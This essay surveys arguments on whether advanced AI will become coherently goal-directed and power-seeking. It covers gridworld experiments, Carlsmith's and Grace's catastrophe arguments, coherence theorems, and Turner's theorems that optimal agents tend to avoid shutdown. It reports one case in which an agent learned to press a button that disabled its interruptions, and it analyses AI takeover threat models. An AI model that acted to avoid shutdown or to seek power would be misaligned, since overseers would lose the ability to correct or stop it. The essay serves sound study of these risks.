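# Is coherent goal-directed behaviour harder in complex environments than toy models suggest?

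## The small models, the catastrophe argument and the objection

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is organised to bring about certain outcomes across varied situations. A chess program that works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays is a narrow example, and a person who saves for ten years to buy a house is a broader one. An agent's choices are coherent when one fixed set of preferences could explain them all. A saver who gambles the savings away every few months is less coherent than either a steady saver or a steady gambler.

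Both ideas are central to a dispute about advanced AI. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend would seek power, with disastrous results. People who make this catastrophe argument often picture an agent that consistently pursues one goal for a long time. The clearest examples of such agents come from toy models, which are deliberately small formal or simulated settings where researchers can study an agent exactly. Critics answer that coherence is easy to achieve in a toy model but hard in a setting as complex as a company or a laboratory, and that the catastrophe argument does not account for this difficulty.

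### An agent in a corridor

Most toy models of agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

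A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts these pieces together: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. Earlier history makes no difference to what happens next unless the state records it. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards. Usually the sum includes discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

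return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent moves along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and G, going one square left or right per step, with a wall to the left of A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move gives nothing, and γ is 0.9. We can find the best policy by working backwards from G. From C, one step right collects the reward, so C is worth 1. From B, one step right gives no reward but leads to C, so B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step left from B leads to A, so it is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Turning back never helps from the other squares either, so the best policy is to go right everywhere.

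The general rule behind this calculation is the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a state equal to the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Chance changes the numbers and leaves the method alone. If each move fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it stood, C, B and A are worth about 0.99, 0.88 and 0.78, and going right is still best.

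This agent needs nothing extra to be coherent, because all its choices come from one short table of values and so cannot work against each other. The discount factor also affects the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the agent's choices must fit together. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is fifty steps away is worth about 0.005 now, so an agent will give up almost no immediate reward for it. With γ at 0.99, the same reward is worth about 0.6.

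### What the small models assume

A gridworld extends the corridor to two dimensions. It is a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves step by step towards rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of these boards, none larger than ten squares by ten, for studying safety problems in isolation. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps.

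On one board, the path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the run. A button off the direct path disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses five of these boards to test agents, puts the direct route at 8 steps and 42 points and the detour by the button at 12 steps and 38 points. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes at −100, so the direct route averages −29, and an agent that counts only points does much better by pressing the button. The designers wanted an agent that would leave the button alone. They trained two learning algorithms, and one of them, A2C, learned to press it. The interruptions did not affect what the other, Rainbow, learned, as theory predicted for its way of learning.

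Pressing the button is a small example of pursuing an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with many other aims. Continued operation is a standard one. A2C got no reward for staying switched on, but it could not reach the goal while frozen.

An agent in the corridor or on such a board has advantages that few agents elsewhere enjoy:

- It sees the whole state, and somebody has listed every state there is. Compare the office robot in Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, which cannot tell whether mail is waiting unless it is in the mail room, and whose sensors sometimes miss the mail even there. That robot acts under partial observability: it sees only part of the state that matters.
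- It knows the rules, or can learn them by cheap repetition. The agents of Leike and colleagues had a million steps of practice on each board. When the researchers changed the layout of a board containing lava, the trained agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole run.
- Its reward is fixed and correct. In the textbook the reward lies outside the agent's control by definition, because it defines the task. The safety boards drop correctness on purpose, scoring the agent on a hidden performance function as well as the visible reward, but the reward itself stays put.
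- It stands outside the board, where nothing that happens can alter how it thinks.
- Computation is free. The corridor took a few multiplications, and no clock ran while the agent did them.
- It can start again. Each run begins from a fresh board, whatever the agent ruined in the last one.

It matters a good deal whether an agent stands outside the board. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of it and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is any AI system that runs on a physical computer. AIXI, the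 best-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is in Alexei's position. It assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Size is the other large difference. A ten-by-ten grid on which only the agent's position varies has 100 states. The office robot's world in Boutilier and colleagues' survey has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether somebody has asked for coffee. That makes 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. Three hundred such facts would be a thin description of a small firm: who is at work today, which invoices are unpaid, which machines are running. They give 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no computer will ever write out a table of values that long. The corridor method, which visits every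 state, therefore has no direct extension to a firm. Planning in such a setting may still be possible, because most facts have no bearing on most actions, and Boutilier and colleagues wrote their survey largely to explain how a planner can exploit such structure.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" acknowledges that its simple boards "overlook all the problems that arise due to complexity of challenging tasks". It defends them as a minimal check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on an easy board is unlikely to behave safely in a hard setting. That seems right so long as the agent is equally competent in both. But to press the button, the agent had to find it, connect it with the freezing and learn that the detour increased its reward. A richer environment could make any of those steps too hard, and the failure seen on the board would then disappear only because the agent was no longer competent enough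 to commit it.

### The catastrophe argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the argument carefully before criticising it. The reconstruction has three premises:

I. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.

II. The outcomes such systems want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights".

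III. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans, either quickly or by slowly gathering resources.

Grace lists reasons for each. Goal-directed systems are economically useful, and training may produce them by accident. "Coherence arguments", which are theorems about ideal agents, also supposedly give an inconsistent agent a reason to become more consistent. Good goals are hard to specify, and a goal such as maximising a company's revenue can be useful for years before it does serious damage. No one has a procedure that reliably gives a machine the goal its makers chose.

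Proponents have since argued for premise I by appealing to selection. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares prehistoric people who kept working towards a sharper axe or a hot meal with others who lazed about looking at the water. The first group got more of what they needed, so evolution gave humans desires that they pursue doggedly. On this view, training that selects machines for success will make them pursue goals in a similar way, whether or not they feel anything like determination.

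Goal-directedness is explicit in Premise I, and Premise II depends on a stronger form of it. Grace points out that a bad goal is alarming in a utility maximiser, an agent that always acts to get the highest expected score from a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically. Such an agent has some reason to want control of anything that could raise its score. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but they come into conflict when their projects need the same energy. A system that merely tends towards some outcome need not seize every opportunity to bring it about, and Grace builds an objection on such weakly goal-directed systems. The goal's time horizon also matters, since someone whose main concern is to win a timed chess game already under way should not spend the afternoon raising money for better chess research.

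A longer version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan as agents and are strategically aware.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
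3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

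Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole chain about 5%, then in May 2022 raised the overall probability to more than 10%. It is the product of the premises' probabilities, so an objection that only halves the probability of one premise still halves the overall probability.

Premise 1 introduces the planning agent. Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean that a system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a world model, which is its internal representation of how the environment responds to actions. "Strategic awareness" means that the world model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its world model covers only the game. Premises 4 and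 5 need both properties, because a system would have to represent the off switch and plan around it to keep humans from using it. Premise 6 is a judgement about value and needs neither.

Carlsmith also explains why a planner is so much more dangerous. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. AI systems that do not seek power could also do a great deal of harm, but people could notice and contain it because the systems would not be working against them.

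Carlsmith's version of the argument makes weaker assumptions about its agents. It does not assume that they maximise expected utility, that they plan in all circumstances, or that their objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. The fact that no physical machine is a perfect maximiser therefore does not refute any of the six premises. A critic has to show either that real systems will fail to meet even this weaker standard, or that agents which only just meet it would not do what premise 5 describes.

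### Three senses of "harder"

Grace shows what the argument is missing by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals diverge from human welfare, and they are more capable than any individual, yet few people conclude that they will end humanity. One might reply that corporations consist of humans, that they are not clever enough, or that they are not coherent enough. Anyone who gives the last reply is treating coherence as a premise and must give some reason to expect it of machines.

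Critics who say that coherence is harder than the toy models suggest mean at least three different things by it.

Some people who make the objection mean that coherent agents are hard to build. Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer* argues that nobody knows how to make machines that "pursue goals coherently and persistently", because language models and similar systems lack adequate world models, an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in the concepts they use to describe the world. If this is right, it weakens Carlsmith's premise 1, and with it Grace's premise I, but only for as long as engineers can't build such agents. Constantin concluded that they were more than ten years away. One reader replied that a person who thought they were distant but very hard to make safe should still be worried. That seems correct, because the claim mainly affects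 the date in Carlsmith's argument. Another reader doubted that there would even be a delay, since systems that play video games can learn about causes by acting in a world and seeing what follows.

A different claim is that greater capability does not bring greater coherence. A critic who makes this claim accepts that very capable systems will exist but doubts that their mistakes will point in one direction. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran experiments to test whether AI might fail "by being a hot mess", through unpredictable and self-undermining behaviour that serves no consistent objective. This possibility bears on Carlsmith's premise 4 and on the step to Grace's premise II, because inconsistent errors can cause accidents but do not add up to a bid for power. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* disputes what the experiments measured. It objects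 that the study defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that a rock is extremely coherent under this definition.

A clever system might notice and repair its own inconsistencies, but a repair can leave it inconsistent, as Grace shows with a small example. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices something wrong with its view of oranges and pears, and decides to rate them equal. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears equal, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help.

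The remaining claim concerns how much an AI would gain from coherence. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that an AI could form strategies and follow them for years, but they doubt that it would gain much by doing so. They argue that the real world is chaotic enough that, past some time horizon, a brilliant forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb, so an AI engineer will be far more valuable than an AI chief executive. The long-range planner would also face humans equipped with powerful AI tools built for short tasks. If they are right, Carlsmith's premise 5 and Grace's III are in doubt, because a machine might seek power and still fail to get enough of it. The incentives in premise 2 would also weaken somewhat, since fewer buyers would want a long-range planner.

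Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. If a laboratory built a persistent, single-minded agent next year, that would refute Constantin's claim but not Barak and Edelman's argument, because the agent, like everyone else, would still be unable to predict very far ahead. Evidence against Barak and Edelman could weaken Constantin's claim somewhat, because if long-range planning turned out to be very profitable, companies would have good reason to spend heavily on overcoming whatever now makes coherent agents hard to build.

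## What theorems about ideal agents prove

The coherence arguments on Grace's list are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values. If the arguments are sound, more capable agents should be more coherent, because they would notice these losses and stop them.

### Money pumps and expected utility

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and finally A for B, at the same price. The agent has A again and is 3 dollars poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a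 higher number than A.

The best-known theorem in this area is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
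- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities come from the agent's preferences. For example, if we set the utility of a house to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0, and the agent is indifferent between a car and a 60% chance of the house, then the car's utility is 0.6. The agent must then prefer the car to a coin flip for the house, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

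This theorem does not involve losing money. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, makes the same complaint about the results that AI safety writers usually cite, and finds none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that link, but they rest on their own assumptions, and the essay contends that they fail to show that an agent's preferences must be complete.

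Consider someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, so their preferences have a gap, which violates completeness. A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering to swap their egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Someone who accepts both trades has lost a dollar for nothing. But their preferences don't force them to accept both, and they can avoid the loss with a policy of never taking something worse than an option they already turned down. The essay proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent avoids every money pump of this kind without being a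 utility maximiser.

The circular trader cannot avoid a loss this way. After trading A for C, it would have to refuse B, even though it prefers B to C. The essay therefore does not refute the simplest money pump, but an agent can avoid sure losses without satisfying all of the theorem's axioms. This matters because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms, the most careful ones found for the essay, all assume completeness.

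### Any behaviour maximises something

A more basic objection comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in the 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any agent whatsoever, and let h stand for the whole history of what it has observed and done so far. Define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

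The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so the agent maximises this function. Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both maximise expected utility, but neither is goal-directed in any ordinary sense. The construction also covers the circular trader, which gets the maximum score for handing over its 3 dollars.

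The trick works because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. The trader is inconsistent if outcomes are things such as A, B and C, but if they are entire histories of the world, the trader may like going in circles, and nobody can show otherwise by watching it. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but has not been exploited.

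Coherence alone therefore excludes no behaviour, so we cannot conclude from it that an intelligent machine will seek power. Shah adds that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals either. A machine could in principle contain an excellent predictor of the world whose output had no effect on what the machine did. Shah grants that nobody would want to build such a machine. An argument that relies on this may be a good one, but it depends on what people will build and pay for, so it is not a theorem.

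### Coherence without labelled states

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that people know what inconsistency looks like only in toy settings. If he is right, we can't dismiss this reading of "outcome" as perverse by claiming that inconsistency is obvious. The theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment, over hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, whereas claims about advanced AI are about what a system does over time, with imperfect information. To apply the theorem to those claims, we have to extend its definition of inconsistency, and Ngo tried the two obvious ways.

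If the agent's preferences are about whole trajectories, or complete courses of events, Shah's construction applies and every sequence of actions is coherent. The preferences could instead be about states, or snapshots of the world at an instant. An agent that pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley and 50 more to return to San Francisco then correctly counts as incoherent. But limiting preferences to states also excludes ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot shows whether this has happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false.

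Further problems arise even if an agent cares only about states. If it is indifferent between all of them, any behaviour is consistent with its preferences. If it sees only part of the state, an observer can always invent odd prior beliefs that would justify its behaviour. And outside a toy model, the agent never returns to the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so each choice was between options that had never been available before. In a gridworld, by contrast, a square is the same state on every visit because the designer has left everything else out of the model.

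People judge whether behaviour is consistent by ignoring small differences between situations. Somebody who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer one second later seems inconsistent, even though the situation has changed slightly because they now remember the first offer. But no theorem specifies which differences are small enough to ignore. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behaviour, and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement.

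This result is stronger than the claim that coherence is hard to achieve in a complex environment, but less useful to critics of the catastrophe argument. If formal coherence is undefined for a machine running a company, proponents can't derive the machine's goals from the theorem, and critics can't use the same concept to show that it will behave inconsistently. Both sides need another way to describe how consistently a system pursues an outcome.

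### Pressure towards coherence, and simpler utility functions

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks people draw too much from it. A coherent agent could behave in any way, but all behaviours need not be equally likely. And an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it, since coherence depends on what the agent actually wants.

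In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts 1 dollar off in return for using the gym only in the evening. Its owner now pays 6 dollars and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it has three ordinary preferences, for its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is losing money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will change too. Its makers and competitors may also put pressure on it to change.

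An agent that becomes coherent will probably resemble its old self. If it used to be indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some intricate sequence of trades. It also wastes less, just as a company gets more done under any one of three chief executives than by cycling through all three and their different plans. Grace therefore guesses that pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards goal-directedness.

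AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold before the pressure to become coherent changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to bother with, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. According to the summary, the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace also points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

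A complex environment makes the biggest difference when an agent has to detect circles in its own preferences. The circular trader has three comparisons to check. An agent with separate preferences about 1,000 things has 499,500 pairs to compare and about 166 million triples that might form a circle. It can avoid this work by deriving every choice from one scoring rule, as the agent in the corridor did, but somebody or something must first have given it one that covers everything it will meet.

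Ngo replied to Grace that nobody has said what the preferences inside a real agent are. Grace tentatively defines a preference as something that tends to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not know how to proceed. Shah replied that the argument works well enough for an agent that already cares about something simple, but that this assumes some goal-directedness at the start. Grace largely agreed. On this view, coherence pressure could make a weakly goal-directed agent strongly goal-directed, but it probably does nothing to an agent with no goals.

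Another reply is to let utility depend only on a few simple features of the world, such as how much money the agent has. This rules out the construction with 1s and 0s, and the circular trader is then wasting its money. Shah agrees that an agent which explicitly represents and maximises a utility function will usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple to be written down. The dispute is about why anyone should expect a machine to be like this.

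The best argument for expecting coherent behaviour from real systems is that training produces it. Reinforcement learning scores a system on what happens after it acts. A policy that runs in circles scores lower than one that doesn't, so training tends to remove it, along with any unlimited preference for circling. This seems right wherever the score reflects the waste. But the argument applies to particular training methods, and it gives less assurance about situations in which the system was never scored.

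Some people prefer a looser test, on which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. The twitching robot rightly fails this test, because "it twitches" is a shorter and equally accurate theory. But the result depends partly on who is predicting, since some of Shah's relatives understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want things.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

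Coherence arguments are about whether an agent will have a goal. Another group of theorems assumes that it has one and is about which actions would serve most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard treatment. It uses an MDP with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The reward function, which gives each state a reward, can vary. The agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy for its reward function. The paper examines how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

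For example, suppose an agent can either commit, which takes it to outcome A for ever, or wait, which takes it to a junction where it chooses outcome B, C or D and stays there for ever. The rewards of the states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will end up at the outcome with the highest reward. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so committing is optimal one time in four and waiting three times in four.

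The discount factor γ changes the answer. Call the reward at A a, the reward at the junction j, and the best of the rewards at B, C and D m. After rescaling, committing is worth a and waiting is worth (1 − γ)j + γm. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, j averages 1/2 and m averages 3/4, which gives

chance that waiting is optimal = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) waits half the time, while one with γ = 0.9 waits 72.5% of the time, so the preference for keeping options open comes from caring about later rewards.

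Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best return an agent could get from there. They leave out the reward for the state it is already in and rescale the total so that it stays finite when γ approaches 1:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the value of the state under the best policy and R(s) is its own reward. In the example, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more of it, so waiting seeks more power than committing.

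The theorems do not need independent rewards. Take any reward function and reshuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. If A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is at A in six of them, and the other 18 favour waiting. More generally, suppose that relabelling some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent maximising its average reward, the larger set is optimal under at least as many reshuffles as the smaller, provided that neither set overlaps with the remaining options. This is because swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. A related theorem holds for every value of γ but needs a more exact symmetry.

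These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the main example, an agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has two states that the agent can move between, but in the left room it can rest in only one of them. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. For a far-sighted agent, the left room's resting state has a power of about 0.58, and a state in the right room has about 0.67. Most reward functions therefore favour the right room over the left, and either room over shutdown.

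The same reasoning applies to a position in Pac-Man where a ghost will kill the player immediately if the player goes left. Under the same rules, most reward functions other than the game's usual score make it optimal to stay alive, because a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes and a dead player only one.

Seeking power is not always optimal, even in these models. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and keeps three final outcomes available, while going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and keeps only two of them. Yet when rewards are independent, north-east is optimal two times in three, because an agent that wants either of those two outcomes reaches it sooner that way.

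### What a larger world does to the result

Complexity seems to strengthen an ideal agent's tendency to keep its options open. If waiting kept 99 outcomes open instead of three, waiting would be optimal 99 times in a hundred. Turner and colleagues expect this incentive to be stronger in more complex environments, but this is an intuition they have not proved.

An appendix to the same paper shows that an agent with limited abilities may behave differently. In its example, the agent starts by going left or right. On the left, half of the available actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, another to outcome 4, and all the rest to outcome 5. There are 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ available actions, so an agent that learns by trial and error will never find the two that lead to outcomes 3 and 4. Under the theorem, right ranks above left because it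 has three outcomes rather than two. In practice the agent can reach two outcomes by going left and only one by going right, so left is the better choice for most of its possible goals.

Many options in a rich environment give an agent no power because it can't find them. Some sequence of keystrokes might put an AI system in charge of a bank, but that wouldn't help the system unless it could find the sequence. Turner and colleagues define a version of power relative to the policies an agent knows, and on this definition an agent gains power simply by learning. A more capable system would be closer to the ideal agent, but how close depends on how well it can plan in an environment too large to search exhaustively.

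### What the critics say is missing

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the catastrophe argument. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but concern for other people and the law would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught. An agent with several goals can want power and still reject what it would have to do to get it.

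The theorems are compatible with an agent that seeks the best possible position from which to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone else. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent that favours keeping options open also need not try to maximise the chance that they stay open.

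Thorstad's most damaging example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move about in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour it over either room. In the example with the junction, replacing A with 100 such states would make committing optimal 100 times in 103. So either there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second view, but notes that it gives up the counting that the conclusion about shutdown depends on.

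The objection defeats the idea that one can count reward functions without knowing anything about the agent. Like Ngo's objection, it arises because the number of states depends on how somebody chose to divide up the world. It is weaker if there are independent reasons to think that a machine will care about certain features of the world outside it. A machine whose goal is to run a factory well has little use for a million ways of counting sheep, but it may benefit in several ways from staying switched on. The reasons for expecting a machine to care about particular features have to come from its training, because the theorem does not provide them.

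Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting across rearranged goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Swapping the values around might produce an agent that prefers one of the rooms, but the original agent acts on the values it has. The count would be a sensible guide if goals were assigned at random, but developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

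The main question is then whether training gives a system roughly the right goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. An agent trained in a simple game to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer and milder as training covers more situations. As evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a moral problem when the question described it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task when nobody points the problem out.

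In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney is less dismissive of the theorems' conclusion and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. A scientist and a politician, for example, might disagree about whether owning a laboratory or a newspaper gives someone more power. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the theorems are more informative about the extreme case that worries proponents than about the ordinary systems that researchers can study now.

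### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli, who co-wrote the original theorems, later dropped the assumption that critics find least realistic, that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) requires only that the agent be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some parameter can redirect its choices from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The parameter could be a reward function or an arbitrary setting.

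One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule with a parameter that can be any whole number from 1 to 6. The rule picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goal and does no planning, but it picks B for five of the six settings. It is retargetable because changing the parameter from 1 to any other number switches its choice from A to B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable, so results of this kind don't apply to it. For retargetable rules, they show that most parameter settings lead to the larger set of outcomes. They describe this as a tendency to seek power when the smaller set is death or shutdown and the larger set is everything a working agent can still do.

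Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the extension as answering the objection that the real world is not fully observable and real agents are not optimal. The extension covers decision-makers that learn by interacting with their environment, which the thesis illustrates with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It also covers agents that choose at random. An agent that picked among the four outcomes in the earlier example with equal probability would also avoid A three times in four.

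The extended result addresses the objection that real machines will be too incoherent for the theorems to apply, because it doesn't require them to be coherent. But the random agent also shows how little "seeking power" means in this result. That agent tends to end up with more options only because more of the possible outcomes lead to them. It would not work around an obstacle to reach those options or defend them against anyone who tried to take them away, and premises 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's argument require those abilities.

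Several assumptions still limit how far the extended result applies to trained systems. The most important is that the theorem counts all parameter settings equally, whereas developers choose settings deliberately and discard results they dislike. If they train a model to accept shutdown, and it continues to do so whatever task it gets, then its response to shutdown is like the rule that always picks A. Only experiments can settle whether current training methods can produce such a model and whether it would still accept shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

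Whether the theorem applies also depends on what the parameter is. For the simple rule, it is a number that somebody can read and change. A language model's behaviour depends on its training data, the rewards it received and its current instructions. To apply the theorem, a researcher would have to show that changing one of these redirects the model between the relevant sets of outcomes in the required way. A model that follows instructions is retargetable in the everyday sense, since its user can give it almost any task. But this does not mean that most instructions would lead it to resist being switched off, because many tasks finish quickly and would not be done any better if the model kept running afterwards.

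Finally, the sets of outcomes have to be ones that the system can reach, which partly depends on how other people act. Staying switched on leaves a Pac-Man player with thousands of possible futures because the ghosts follow fixed rules. If an AI system at a company resisted shutdown, engineers would soon notice and respond, and the system might have fewer options than if it had complied.

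## Planning in an environment too large to model

The theorems about power assume a policy already exists. Finding one is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends on the environment. For the small firm with its 300 yes-or-no facts, the corridor method would need a table of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values.

### Branching and hidden state

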